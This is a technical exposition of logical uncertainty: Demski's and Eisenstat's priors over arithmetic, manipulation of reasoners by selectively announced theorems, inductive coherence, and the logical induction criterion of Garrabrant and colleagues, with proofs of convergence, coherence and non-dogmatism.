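People discussing the theorem at the time wondered whether it was a special case of Theorem 3.7 in Gaifman and Snir's 1982 paper, but those who had looked at the paper thought it probably was not. They were discussing an informal version, in which any coherent, approximable assignment that gives every true Π1 sentence probability 1 gives some true Π2 sentence probability 0. This version is vacuously true because no such assignment exists, as the proof with R shows. The theorem has content for reasoners whose limiting beliefs are not fully coherent.

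Neither version can be a special case of a theorem about Gaifman and Snir's probabilities. Those probabilities all give every true arithmetical sentence probability 1, so none gives a true Π2 sentence a low probability. Also, none is definable on the whole language, whereas Sawin and Demski's theorem is about probabilities that a program can approximate.

Their paper does, however, let us prove a related result. They showed that a prior over coin tosses gives probability 0 to the sentence T, "toss x lands heads exactly when x is the code number of a true arithmetical sentence", if its values on elementary empirical sentences are definable. We can turn any definable coherent assignment over PA into such a prior. For each sentence X, the toss numbered by X's code lands heads with the probability assigned to X, and combinations of tosses get the probabilities of the matching combinations of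 sentences. Since this prior gives T probability 0, the probability that the first n true arithmetical sentences in a given list all hold must tend to 0 as n grows.

Each of these conjunctions is true. Every definable coherent assignment over PA therefore gives arbitrarily low probabilities to some truths of arithmetic, whether or not it becomes certain of the true Π1 sentences. But this argument does not limit how many quantifiers those truths contain, while Sawin and Demski's theorem gives examples among the Π2 sentences.

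## Demski's prior: coherence with provability, and updating on theorems

The Gaifman condition forces a coherent assignment over PA to agree with arithmetical truth, so no program can compute it, even in the limit. Coherence alone depends only on what PA proves. Theorems have probability 1, and if PA proves that two sentences cannot both be true, the probability of their disjunction is the sum of their probabilities. Some coherent assignments are limit-computable, including a prior that Demski proposed in 2012.

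### Completing PA sentence by sentence

A theory is complete if, for every sentence, it contains either that sentence or its negation. Any complete consistent theory that includes PA yields a coherent assignment that gives probability 1 to every sentence in the theory and 0 to all others. Every coherent assignment over PA is a weighted average of such assignments, possibly infinitely many.

Mercier and colleagues complete PA by adding each sentence on a list, or its negation if PA and the earlier choices refute the sentence. No program can always determine whether a refutation exists, but a program can revise its answers as it checks more proofs. On day t it considers only the first t proofs and includes a sentence unless one of them refutes it. Its answer for the first sentence can change only once, from "in" to "out". The answer for the second sentence may then change again, because it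 depends on the first. The sequence of answers for the first n sentences changes at most 2^n − 1 times, so it eventually settles, and the completion is limit-computable.

Conditioning cannot change probabilities of 0 and 1, so Mercier and colleagues average several completions that start from different observations. In arithmetic, we can likewise average a completion that starts with B (the consistency of PA) and one that starts with not-B. The average is still limit-computable, and so are its conditional probabilities, because they are ratios of limit-computable numbers.

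We might hope for guesses that only rise towards the probability, since each guess would then be a lower bound on it. Mercier and colleagues doubt that beliefs without such a guarantee are any use to finite reasoners, and they prove that no coherent assignment over PA allows guesses that only rise or guesses that only fall. Their proof builds a theory by going through all the sentences and choosing each one or its negation, whichever we first find to have positive probability together with the earlier choices. Every finite part of this theory has positive probability and is therefore consistent with PA, so the theory is a completion of PA. If a program could compute the probabilities, it could also compute this completion, which contradicts Gödel's theorem.

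Rising guesses would be enough to compute the probabilities, because P(X) = 1 − P(not-X). Rising guesses for X give lower bounds on P(X), rising guesses for not-X give falling upper bounds, and the two converge to P(X). Mercier and colleagues omit this step and instead assume that a program can list a theory computed from one-sided guesses, which is not true in general.

### A theory drawn at random

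The completion depends on the order of the list, which is arbitrary. Demski, in *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), leaves the order to chance:

1. Draw a sentence from a random grammar, which picks each symbol with a fixed probability. Longer sentences need more picks, so shorter ones tend to be likelier.
2. Keep the sentence if it is consistent with those already kept. Otherwise discard it.
3. Repeat forever.

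The probability of X is the probability that the process ever keeps X. Demski starts with no axioms, but for arithmetic we can start with the axioms of PA.

The idea comes from theories of sequence prediction in which a computer runs on random bits, which makes simple patterns more likely than complicated ones. One could apply such a theory directly to logic by letting the n-th bit stand for whether the n-th sentence is true. Demski points out that the random programs would produce bits without regard to what they stand for, so even after we had accepted a sentence, its negation would still have some probability.

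Demski's process avoids this. A theorem never contradicts the sentences already kept, so with probability 1 the process eventually draws and keeps it, as it does anything that follows from a kept sentence. The process never keeps both X and not-X, and once it rules one out, the other follows from what it has kept. With probability 1 it therefore builds a completion of PA, so the prior is coherent.

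Sentence A, "2^400 − 593 is prime", has probability 1 because it is a theorem. B, not-B, C (Goodstein's theorem) and not-C are each consistent with PA, and any of them could be the first sentence drawn, so each has positive probability. C implies B, and C is less probable than B because "B and not-C" is also consistent with PA and therefore has positive probability.

The prior is therefore not dogmatic about anything PA leaves open. But its values for B and C depend on the grammar, and nothing makes them approach 1. As with every coherent assignment over PA, checking instances cannot raise the probability of B. Demski acknowledges that the probability of a generalisation does not in general approach 1 as more instances are checked, and notes that this fits the semantics of first-order logic, though it seems undesirable in other cases.

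No program can run the process exactly, because no program can always determine whether a new sentence is consistent with the old ones. Demski's approximation builds one random theory after another. While building the t-th theory, it spends time t searching for a contradiction after adding each random sentence, and removes that sentence if it finds one. It moves on to the next theory when the current one contains X or not-X. Undetected contradictions become rarer as t grows, so the share of theories that contain X approaches the prior probability of X.

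These approximations can be uncertain about theorems. Until the program finds a connection between A and the sentences it has kept, A's probability depends only on whether A or not-A comes up first. If the grammar makes them equally likely, A has probability 1/2. Savage's bettor, who knows that about one number in 277 near 2^400 is prime, would want a much lower probability.

Giving the program this frequency would not help much, because of a problem that Paul Christiano noticed and Hahn (2013) describes in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, a note from a MIRI workshop. Suppose we learn that exactly 90 of 100 logically unrelated statements are true. Without further information, each should have probability 0.9. But Demski's process in effect tosses a fair coin for each statement it reaches, so after about 20 statements it has used up the ten falsehoods and must make the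 rest true. It tends to reach short statements first, so these have a probability close to 1/2. Hahn's own example has 10^100 statements, and even a statement about an enormous number gets about 1/2 if the number has a short description, such as 2^400 − 593.

### Constraints on the guesses before the limit

*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) makes the more general criticism that coherence in the limit does not constrain any particular guess. A program could give A a probability of one in a billion until it had tested the number, then switch to 1, and still be coherent in the limit. We could require the program to be certain, at stage n, of every theorem with a proof of at most n lines, but this would not restrict the probability it gives a theorem before it reaches the proof.

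They propose constraints on sequences of sentences instead. They call a sequence X₁, X₂, X₃, … quickly computable if a program can write down Xₙ in a time polynomial in n. It need not prove Xₙ. Let Pₙ be the program's probabilities at stage n. The program is inductively coherent if it meets three conditions:

- Pₙ of a contradiction tends to 0.
- Pₙ(Xₙ) converges whenever the sequence is quickly computable and PA proves that each Xₙ implies the next.
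- Pₙ(Xₙ) + Pₙ(Yₙ) + Pₙ(Zₙ) tends to 1 whenever all three sequences are quickly computable and, for each n, PA proves that exactly one of Xₙ, Yₙ and Zₙ is true.

If Yₙ and Zₙ are always contradictions, the last condition covers any quickly computable sequence of theorems Xₙ. It requires Pₙ(Xₙ) to approach 1, even if the proofs grow so fast that the program can never find the proof of Xₙ by stage n. The conditions also imply coherence in the limit, because a sequence that repeats a single sentence is quickly computable.

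For example, exactly one of the ten sentences "the 10^n-th digit of π is 0" through "the 10^n-th digit of π is 9" is true for each n. An inductively coherent program must therefore give them probabilities whose sum approaches 1 as n grows, even if it has not had time to compute the digits.

To meet the conditions, Garrabrant and colleagues change Demski's process so that it draws random programs and treats each program's output as a list of sentences, which may be infinite. The process keeps the whole list if it is consistent with everything kept so far and otherwise discards all of it. A computable approximation draws 2^n programs at stage n, runs each for 2^n steps and searches proofs of length up to 2^n for contradictions.

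Suppose a program prints the theorems X₁, X₂, X₃, …. For large enough N, it is almost certainly among the first N programs drawn. Any program drawn earlier that contradicts it must be inconsistent with PA, and the approximation eventually detects this. From then on, the approximation accepts the theorems as the program prints them, without finding their proofs first. Every sentence consistent with PA still has positive probability, at least 2^−k if a program of k bits prints it and nothing else, so B stays strictly between 0 and 1.

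Inductive coherence is too weak for Savage's bettor. It constrains what happens along infinite sequences, so it allows any guess about A at any particular stage. It also allows very unequal probabilities for the ten possible digits, although most people would give each 1/10. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge this. An algorithm in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (2015) can learn such frequencies, but it is unclear whether its probabilities for undecidable sentences converge at all. *Inductive Coherence* leaves open how to combine the two approaches.

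### How true theorems can mislead

These programs recalculate their probabilities at each stage, but they don't have to do so by conditioning the old values. Gaifman's 2004 rule requires a reasoner to condition on whatever has become provable. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016), Demski showed that someone who chooses which theorems to prove can manipulate such a reasoner, pushing its belief in a sentence up and down as far as they like without ever making a false statement.

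The simplest version of the result, which Demski credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, makes three assumptions about the reasoner's initial probabilities:

- A program can compute them.
- They are propositionally coherent, meaning that they obey the probability axioms as far as "and", "or" and "not" are concerned. They need not reflect any other logical connections, such as those that depend on quantifiers.
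- No theorem of PA has probability 0.

The key lemma is that for any sentence X with positive probability, PA has a theorem T with P(T | X) ≤ 1/2. Suppose instead that every theorem had a probability above 1/2 given X. If PA refutes a sentence S, then not-S is a theorem, so S would have a probability below 1/2 given X. A program could then separate the theorems from the refutable sentences by checking which sentences have a probability above 1/2 given X, and no program can do that. (If the program can only approximate the probabilities, the argument works with 2/3 in place of 1/2.)

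The adversary now announces "if X then T", which is a theorem because T is. This rules out only the case where X is true and T is false. X loses at least half of its probability while not-X loses none, so the odds on X fall by at least half. The new probabilities satisfy the same three assumptions, so the adversary can find another suitable theorem and repeat the process. To raise the probability of X, the adversary lowers that of not-X in the same way.

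Suppose a reasoner gives B probability 1/2. Let T₁, T₂, … be true statements about whether remote digits of π are odd or even. The reasoner has not computed these digits, so each statement has probability 1/2, independently of the others and of B. When the adversary announces "if B then T₁", the probability of B falls to 1/3. After ten such announcements, each using a new digit, the odds on B are 1 to 1,024. Ten announcements of the form "if not-B then T", again using new digits, return B to 1/2, and ten more of these raise the odds to 1,024 to 1. If the adversary had announced the digits themselves, B would have stayed at 1/2.

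The same trick works on a sentence that somebody will later prove. Twenty-two theorems can lower the probability of A from one in 277 to less than one in a billion, and it recovers only when the reasoner sees a proof of A. PA neither proves nor refutes B. If the reasoner gives positive probability to every sentence that PA leaves open, the probability of B never reaches 0 or 1, so the adversary can continue forever.

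Learning a claim's consequences can still be a good reason to lose confidence in it. Demski's example is the Banach–Tarski theorem, which uses the axiom of choice to show that a ball can be split into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size. Some people trust the axiom less once they know this. The problem arises when somebody selects which consequences the reasoner learns. Demski was less worried about adversaries than about reasoners who mislead themselves by looking for proofs in an unfortunate order.

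Demski's main theorem covers reasoners who condition on "T is provable" instead of on T and who trust that provable sentences are true. An adversary can mislead them in much the same way. One suggestion was that a reasoner should consider how the theorems were chosen, just as someone shown only the red balls from a pit should not conclude that most of the balls are red.

### Eisenstat's prior

*An Untrollable Mathematician* (Demski, 2018) presents a prior, found by Sam Eisenstat, that an adversary can manipulate only to a limited extent. It uses Demski's random process with a weaker test: a sentence is kept unless it contradicts those already kept by the rules for "and", "or" and "not" alone, which a program can always check with a truth table. Eisenstat's new idea was to treat the sequence of kept sentences as a prediction of which theorems will be announced, and in what order. If the n-th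 theorem announced is T, the reasoner conditions on "the n-th sentence kept is T", which is more specific than T.

The process's next step depends only on which sentences it has already kept, so conditioning on the announcements has the same effect as restarting the process with the announced theorems in place. As long as those theorems do not settle X, the process could draw either X or not-X next and would keep it. The probability of X therefore stays between μ(X) and 1 − μ(not-X), where μ gives the probability of drawing a sentence on a single draw.

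We can compare the two ways of updating in the example with B and the digits of π. Suppose that B, ten statements about digits and the negations of all eleven are equally likely to be drawn, and that we can neglect all other sentences. Each of the 22 then has a drawing probability of about 1/22. The probability of B after some number of announcements of the form "if B then T" is:

| Announcements | Conditioning on the theorems | Conditioning on the announcements |
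|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.292 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.164 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.091 |

B still falls in the right-hand column, but it can never go below 1/22, or about 0.045.

Eisenstat's prior satisfies all three assumptions of the earlier result, so an adversary could still mislead a reasoner who used it and conditioned on the bare theorems. Eisenstat avoids this by having the reasoner condition on different evidence.

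The probabilities also converge, even for sentences that nobody ever proves or refutes. For any sentence X, some finite collection of sentences is large enough that the process will almost certainly decide X before it draws anything outside the collection. There are only finitely many ways to assign truth values to the sentences in the collection, so after some point the announcements rule out no more of these assignments. Later announcements can then affect the probability of X only through sentences outside the collection, and so only slightly. The limit therefore depends on which theorems are eventually announced but not on their order. If they include every theorem of PA, the limit is coherent over PA.

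A program can calculate Eisenstat's probabilities to any required accuracy in finite time, whereas it can approximate Demski's only in the limit. Mercier and colleagues did not know how to define a computable probability that learns logically, so they suggested the weaker requirement that a reasoner who has learned X and "if X then Y" should be certain of Y. Eisenstat's prior meets this requirement, because not-Y would contradict the two announced sentences.

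The protection against manipulation is weak for most sentences. The probabilities of drawing each sentence add up to 1, so fewer than 100 sentences can have a drawing probability above 1/100. A reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's hand-drawn version of the argument, pointed out that, whatever the threshold, the probabilities assigned to all but finitely many sentences can still swing between nearly 0 and nearly 1. The reader found it unnatural to protect some instances of a general claim but not others that seem essentially the same.

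The prior also assumes that every future theorem will come from the same random process. The reasoner therefore expects the next announcement to be random, no matter how many an adversary has already chosen. The reasoner resists manipulation but never learns that someone is selecting the theorems.

Appel, in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (2018), identifies two more drawbacks. The prior cannot learn to trust a program that prints an endless list of theorems, as the process in *Inductive Coherence* can. Giving such a list positive probability would conflict with calculating probabilities to a known accuracy, because we might have to wait indefinitely to see whether a program prints X. The prior also allows no uncertainty about complicated tautologies, since it checks every truth table in full, as Gaifman's second version does. Appel tried to fix both problems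 by drawing programs that check lists of sentences within a time limit. But such a check can reject both X and not-X, a problem Appel left unresolved.

Under Eisenstat's prior, B becomes nearly certain only if the probability of drawing not-B is very small, and that probability is set in advance rather than learned from proofs. If the announcements eventually include every theorem of PA and a program can list them, the limit is coherent and limit-computable. It must then give some true Π1 sentence a probability below 1, by the argument about a reasoner's own verdicts.

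### Growing sets of sentences and proofs

The finite set of sentences in Gaifman's 2004 theory grows as a reasoner works. If the set eventually includes every sentence, it also eventually includes all of each proof, since proofs are finite, so each theorem ends up with probability 1. The probabilities of sentences that PA neither proves nor refutes need not converge.

Suppose the reasoner gives B probability 1/2 and then adds ten of its instances, such as "1,000,003 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", without doing the calculations. Gaifman's conditions allow the reasoner to start by giving each instance probability 1/2, independently of B and the other instances. But "if B then this instance" is a logical axiom. Once the set contains all ten such axioms, conditioning lowers the odds on B to 1:1,024. When the reasoner adds the calculations that prove the instances, B's probability returns to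 1/2. Ten new instances lower it again, and so on forever. If the reasoner had added each calculation together with its instance, B's probability would have stayed at 1/2.

Demski's result shows that no computable choice of initial probabilities can prevent such swings if the reasoner learns theorems without their proofs. Gaifman's sets offer some protection because they contain every line of a proof. The obvious proof of "if B then T₁" first proves T₁ and then adds the condition, so T₁ becomes certain too, which leaves B's probability at 1/2 in the example with the digits of π. But as the instances of B show, a consequence of B can enter the set long before the proof of that consequence does.

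We can make the probabilities converge by recalculating them for each new set instead of conditioning the old ones. Hahn adapts Demski's process to a limited set by drawing only sentences in the set and counting only contradictions whose proofs lie within it. As the set grows to include the whole language, the probabilities approach Demski's prior, whatever order the sentences are added in. This is because the process almost certainly decides a given sentence X within some finite number of draws from a finite collection of sentences. Once the set contains this collection and the proofs of any contradictions within it, adding more sentences changes X's probability little.

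A reasoner can recalculate its probabilities and still learn by conditioning. With Eisenstat's prior, restarting the process with the announced theorems in place is the same as conditioning on the announcements. A sequence of local probabilities can therefore converge while the reasoner updates by Bayes' rule, provided that the evidence includes the fact that a theorem was announced at a particular point. Another option is to give up conditioning and let market prices determine how beliefs change, as logical inductors do.

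## Logical inductors: the market criterion and coherence in the limit

In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a theory, which they revised in 2020, in which a reasoner need not update its beliefs by conditioning. They treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices at which others may bet, and require that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk. They prove from this requirement alone that every price converges and that the limits form a coherent assignment.

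### Prices, theorems and plausible worlds

A share in a sentence pays £1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the reasoner names a price between £0 and £1 for each sentence and must buy or sell any number of shares at that price. The price of X on day n, written Pₙ(X), is the reasoner's probability for X on that day. A market is a sequence of such prices that a program can compute.

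Many shares will never pay out, because PA neither proves nor refutes the sentences they are based on. To value them, Garrabrant and colleagues use a deductive process, a program that outputs a finite set of theorems each day and never withdraws any. In their standard example, the set for day n contains every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

Here, a world is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes every theorem published so far true. Plausible worlds need not respect quantifiers. Until the process publishes the relevant logical axiom, a plausible world can make "every number is even or odd" true and "7 is even or odd" false. Each new theorem may rule out some worlds. If every theorem of PA eventually follows from the published ones, the worlds that are never ruled out are exactly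 the completions of PA.

Pettigrew's version of the Dutch book argument also used the worlds that a bettor has not yet ruled out, but it took as given how much a competent bettor should have ruled out. Here the published theorems determine how much the bettor should have ruled out.

### Traders

A trader is a rule that specifies, for each day, finitely many sentences and how many shares of each to buy or sell. It is efficiently computable if a program can write down the orders for day n in time polynomial in n. Each order is a formula that may refer to any price from that day or earlier.

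A trader may compare the prices of X and not-not-X, then buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one, trading a number of shares of each equal to the price difference in pounds. If X costs 40 pence and not-not-X costs 50, it buys a tenth of a share of X and sells a tenth of a share of not-not-X. This earns a penny whether or not X is true. Such a trader can correct an inconsistency in the prices without any information about whether X is true.

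The formulas must be continuous, so that a small change in prices makes only a small change in the orders. Without continuity, a trader could make the reasoner lose money at every price. Let S be the sentence "today's price of S is below 50 pence", and suppose a trader buys a share of S at any price below 50 pence and sells one at any other price. If the price is below 50 pence, S is true and the trader gains more than 50 pence. Otherwise, S is false and the trader keeps at least 50 pence from the sale. A continuous trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must do neither at some price in between, and the reasoner can name that price.

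### The criterion

We value a trader's holdings in a given world by adding the cash it has received, subtracting the cash it has paid, and counting each share as £1 if its sentence is true in that world and nothing otherwise. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days n and all worlds plausible on day n, are bounded below but not above.

Suppose that the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 pence, that a trader buys one share every day, and that the sentence is proved on day 10. After nine purchases, the trader is down £4.50 in the worlds where the sentence is false. On day 10 those worlds are no longer plausible. The trader's ten shares are then worth £10 and have cost £5, and its profit grows by 50 pence every day after that. It has never risked more than £4.50, and its profit grows without limit, so it exploits the market.

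The logical induction criterion is as follows:

*A market satisfies the criterion relative to a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market relative to that process.*

A market that satisfies the criterion is called a logical inductor. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, summarizes the criterion as the condition that no polynomial-time trader with bounded risk can make unbounded profit. This summary leaves out how the criterion measures profit. A trader can exploit the market without profiting in every plausible world, and even if its shares never pay out.

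### Comparison with the classical Dutch book

A study of language models' probabilities, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), gives the classical definition in a convenient form. Suppose someone prices k events at q₁, ..., qₖ. We choose a stake s for each event, positive for buying and negative for selling. The total payoff is

s₁(t₁ − q₁) + ... + sₖ(tₖ − qₖ),

where each t is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. A Dutch book exists if we can choose stakes that make this sum negative in every possible outcome.

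A Dutch book only has to guarantee a loss in the logically possible outcomes, so a bookmaker can make one by knowing a single logical fact that the reasoner does not. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) repeats this observation from Eells.

Logical inductors avoid this problem because the criterion allows a trader to make a finite profit. Limiting the traders' computing power would not be enough, since a trader's program can contain any finite list of truths, including the 87,653rd digit of π. If the correct digit is on sale for 10 pence, such a trader can buy it day after day, but its total profit stays finite if the price rises towards £1 quickly enough. The limit on computing power matters for traders that need a new fact every day.

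A single set of bets is enough for a Dutch book, and *From Prompts to Posteriors* points out that multiplying the stakes makes the loss as large as we like. The logical induction criterion, by contrast, excludes only errors that continue forever. A mistake on a single day does not violate it, because even enormous stakes yield only a finite profit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on finitely many days never affects whether a market is a logical inductor. For example, a logical inductor would still satisfy the criterion if we set every price to 0 on day 23.

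The logical induction criterion is stricter than the classical Dutch book test in one respect, because a trader can exploit a market with unlimited gains in only some of the plausible worlds, while a Dutch book must produce a loss in every outcome.

### A mispriced disjunction

Suppose PA proves that two sentences, φ and ψ, cannot both be true. They might attribute different values to the same remote digit of π. The reasoner prices φ at 0.5, ψ at 0.4 and "φ or ψ" at 0.7. A trader sells one share of φ and one of ψ for a total of 90 pence and buys one share of "φ or ψ" for 70 pence, which leaves it with 20 pence. Its final position depends on the world:

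| World | Trader pays on φ and ψ | Trader receives on "φ or ψ" | Result, with the 20 pence |
|---|---|---|---|
| only φ true | £1 | £1 | +20p |
| only ψ true | £1 | £1 | +20p |
| both false | 0 | 0 | +20p |
| both true | £2 | £1 | −80p |

Once the process has published "φ and ψ are not both true", the last row is no longer plausible. The trade then earns 20 pence at no risk, even if PA never decides φ or ψ, and the trader can repeat it every day that the prices stay the same.

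Even if the reasoner offers these prices only now and then, a trader can still exploit it. Let g be the amount by which the prices of φ and ψ together exceed the price of "φ or ψ", which is 0.2 here. Once the theorem has been proved, the trader can make the same trade with g shares of each sentence whenever g is positive, and do nothing otherwise. This rule is continuous. It never loses money, and it earns g² each time, or 4 pence at these prices. If g were at least 0.2 on infinitely many days, the profits would have no upper bound. In a logical inductor, g can therefore be at least 0.2 on only finitely many days, and the same holds for any other positive gap. If "φ or ψ" is overpriced instead, the opposite trade works.

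### Why prices converge

Suppose the price of a sentence X both fell to 40 pence and rose to 60 pence infinitely often. A trader could buy at the low price and sell at the high one. To keep its orders continuous in the price, it starts buying when the price drops below 45 pence and owns a full share if the price reaches 40. It starts selling when the price rises above 55 pence and has nothing left if the price reaches 60. It never holds more than one share, so it never has more than 45 pence at risk. Each complete round earns at least 10 pence, so infinitely many rounds would give it unlimited profits.

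The limit of one share is essential. A trader that bought 10 shares before selling, then 100, then 1,000 could profit in every round and still fail to exploit the market, because the amount it put at risk would be unbounded.

A price that never settled would cross some such gap infinitely often, so every price in a logical inductor has a limit. Garrabrant and colleagues write P∞(X) for the limit price of X.

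This proof does not depend on whether PA decides X or on the order in which theorems appear. The adversary in Demski's result could choose which theorems to publish each day, even after seeing the earlier prices. As long as a program makes the choices, they form a deductive process, so a logical inductor exists for it. The inductor's prices converge, although the adversary may move them around for a long time first.

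### Why the limits are coherent

Suppose X is a theorem but its price converges to 0.9. Eventually the process has published theorems that establish X, and the price stays below 0.95. A trader that starts buying one share a day at that point gains at least 5 pence a day in every plausible world. Nobody has to know the right starting day, because it is written into the trader's program and the criterion covers traders with every possible starting day. The price of a theorem must therefore converge to 1. The same argument, with a trader that sells instead of buys, shows that the price of a refutable sentence converges to 0.

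The trade in φ, ψ and "φ or ψ" establishes the remaining condition, that if PA proves φ and ψ are mutually exclusive, the limit price of "φ or ψ" is the sum of the limit prices of φ and ψ. These arguments are the classical Dutch book arguments, restated using trades that can be repeated forever.

The limit P∞ is thus coherent in Gaifman's 1964 sense, but without the Gaifman condition. Mercier and colleagues show that every coherent assignment over PA corresponds to exactly one countably additive measure on the completions of PA. For the limit, P∞(X) is the measure of the set of completions that contain X. This measure need not favour the completion that is true of the ordinary numbers.

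The traders that enforce coherence are very simple, since they place nearly the same order every day. Garrabrant and colleagues note that their method would also work with a smaller class of traders, such as those that run in linear time, although the resulting prices would conform to fewer patterns.

### An algorithm that satisfies the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every deductive process has a market that satisfies the criterion, so these results are not vacuous. They prove it by describing a program that computes such a market.

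The program begins by listing the traders. It does this by listing all pairs of a program and a polynomial, because no general method can check whether a program runs in polynomial time. For each pair, it runs the listed program on the input n for the number of steps that the polynomial allows. If the listed program has produced valid orders by then, these are the trader's orders for day n. Otherwise the trader does nothing that day. Every efficiently computable trader appears on this list.

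The next step limits each trader's losses. For every whole number b, the program makes a copy of the trader with a budget of £b. It checks the value of the trader's holdings in every plausible world. A finite truth table is enough for this check because the trader has used only finitely many sentences. If an order could take the copy below −£b, the program scales the order down. Suppose a copy with a budget of £5 is £3 down in some plausible world and places an order that could lose another £4 there. The program halves the order so that the copy loses at most £5 in that world, then shuts the copy down from the next day. A trader that exploits the market has bounded losses, so the limit never affects copies with large enough budgets.

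The program then combines all the copies into one trader. The k-th trader on the list joins on day k, and its copy with budget £b has weight 2^(−k−b). The combined trader can lose at most £2, the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b. If any trader on the list exploits the market, one of its copies does too. The combined trader holds a fixed fraction of that copy's position, and the other copies together can lose at most £2, so the combined trader also exploits the market. The program therefore only has to find prices that the combined trader cannot exploit.

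Each day, the combined trader's orders concern finitely many sentences and depend continuously on that day's prices. If there are m sentences, each possible list of prices is a point in an m-dimensional cube. A price-adjustment rule raises the price of each sentence by the number of shares the trader would buy at the current prices, or lowers it by the number the trader would sell, stopping at 0 or 1. This rule is a continuous map from the cube to itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some list of prices unchanged.

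If a trader buys 0.3 − p shares of a sentence at price p, the fixed point is p = 0.3, where it does not trade. If a trader buys one share at any price, the rule pushes the price up to 1. In general, at a fixed point the trader makes no trade in a sentence, buys it at £1, or sells it at £0. None of these can make a profit in any world.

A fixed point may involve irrational prices, so the program approximates it. On day n, it goes through all finite lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the combined trader gains at most 2^(−n) pounds in any world. Since the orders are continuous, prices close enough to the fixed point meet this bound, and the search always ends. The combined trader's gains over all days add up to at most £1, so it does not exploit the market, and neither does any trader on the list of traders.

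The search for prices limits the combined trader's gain in every world, including worlds that the theorems rule out. The theorems affect the traders' budgets instead. Before the deductive process outputs a theorem, a trader that keeps buying it puts more money at risk every day and eventually reaches its limit. Afterwards, buying carries no risk, so a trader that starts then can continue forever. A trader that keeps selling loses in every plausible world and runs out of money. The combined trader therefore eventually buys at any price noticeably below £1, and only a price near £1 prevents it from making a profit.

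The algorithm is far too slow to use. Even with 20 sentences and prices in whole pence, there are about 10^40 price lists to search. Its running time also depends on the order in which it lists the traders and the fractions, and Garrabrant and colleagues do not specify this order. They concede in their 2017 paper that the way the algorithm updates its beliefs is not very transparent.

### Sentences that PA leaves open

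If PA does not refute X, then P∞(X) is greater than 0, and if PA does not prove X, then P∞(X) is less than 1. Garrabrant and colleagues call this non-dogmatism.

To prove the first half, suppose that PA does not refute X but the price of X tends to 0. A trader with £1 to spend buys one share when the price falls below 50 pence, another when it falls below 25, another below 12.5, and so on. It never spends more than £1, but it eventually owns as many shares as we like. On every day some plausible world makes X true, and in those worlds the trader's wealth has no upper bound. The trader therefore exploits the market, even though the process never publishes X and the shares never pay out. The proof of the second half is the same, except that the trader sells shares instead of buying them.

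This proof depends on counting gains in any plausible world. Sentence B states that PA is consistent. Its negation is false, but PA cannot refute it. Shares in not-B will never pay anything, yet a trader who accumulates them cheaply counts as exploiting the market. Every logical inductor over PA must therefore keep the price of not-B above some positive amount in the limit. Anyone who thinks a reasoner can ignore losses in worlds that are false of the ordinary numbers must explain how the reasoner could recognise those worlds, and the published theorems do not identify them.

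Non-dogmatism applies to the limiting prices, so a logical inductor may still give an open sentence the price 0 on a particular day. The algorithm does this whenever the combined trader's orders for that day do not mention the sentence. The price can rise the next day, whereas a probability of 0 stays at 0 under conditioning.

A stronger theorem covers theories with infinitely many axioms. Suppose the deductive process publishes only truths of pure logic, and the language contains the symbols of arithmetic without any axioms for them. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any consistent theory in this language whose axioms a program can list, the limit prices of the conjunctions of its first n axioms all stay above some fixed positive number. This is stronger than saying that each axiom of PA has a positive limit price. If the axioms had probability 1/2 independently of each other, for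 example, the probability that the first n all hold would tend to 0. If the theorem were false, a trader could buy a share in some conjunction for less than 50 pence, then one in a longer conjunction for less than 25, and so on, spending less than £1 in total. A world in which all the axioms hold always remains plausible, and every share is worth £1 there, so the trader's possible profit would have no limit.

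We can add axioms to a logical inductor by conditioning. The price of X given Y on day n is Pₙ(X and Y)/Pₙ(Y), or 1 if that ratio is above 1 or undefined. If Y is consistent with the background theory, conditioning each day's prices on Y gives a logical inductor over that theory plus Y. We can also turn a logical inductor over pure logic into one over PA by conditioning on a growing list of PA's axioms.

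The proof shows that anyone who could exploit the conditional prices could also exploit the original ones. Suppose Y costs 50 pence and "X and Y" costs 20, so X costs 40 pence given Y. A trader can reproduce a purchase of X at this conditional price by buying one share of "X and Y" and selling 0.4 of a share of Y, which costs nothing overall. If Y is false, the trader breaks even. If Y is true, the trader gains 60 pence or loses 40, depending on whether X is true, just as if it had bought X for 40 pence.

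Garrabrant and colleagues also bound the limit prices of individual sentences. The prefix complexity k of a sentence is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. For each logical inductor there is a constant c > 0 such that every sentence that PA does not refute has a limit price of at least c × 2^(−k), and every sentence that PA does not prove has a limit price of at most 1 − c × 2^(−k). For sentences that PA neither proves nor refutes, the bounds guarantee a greater distance from 0 and 1 the simpler the sentence is. The bounds are loose, since for a sentence with a complexity of 100 bits they exclude only prices within about c × 10^(−30) of 0 or 1.

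### No computable rate of convergence

Non-dogmatism also limits how much we can know about the speed of convergence. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin, and compute a day after which the sentence's price always stays within that margin of £1 if the sentence is a theorem. We could then decide whether PA proves any given X by searching in parallel for a proof of X and for a day on which its price breaks one of these bounds. If X is a theorem, we will find a proof and the price will never break a bound. If X is not a theorem, non-dogmatism implies that its limit price is below £1, so its price will eventually break the bound for a small enough margin. One of the searches would therefore always end and give the right answer, but by the stronger form of Gödel's theorem, no program can decide provability in PA.

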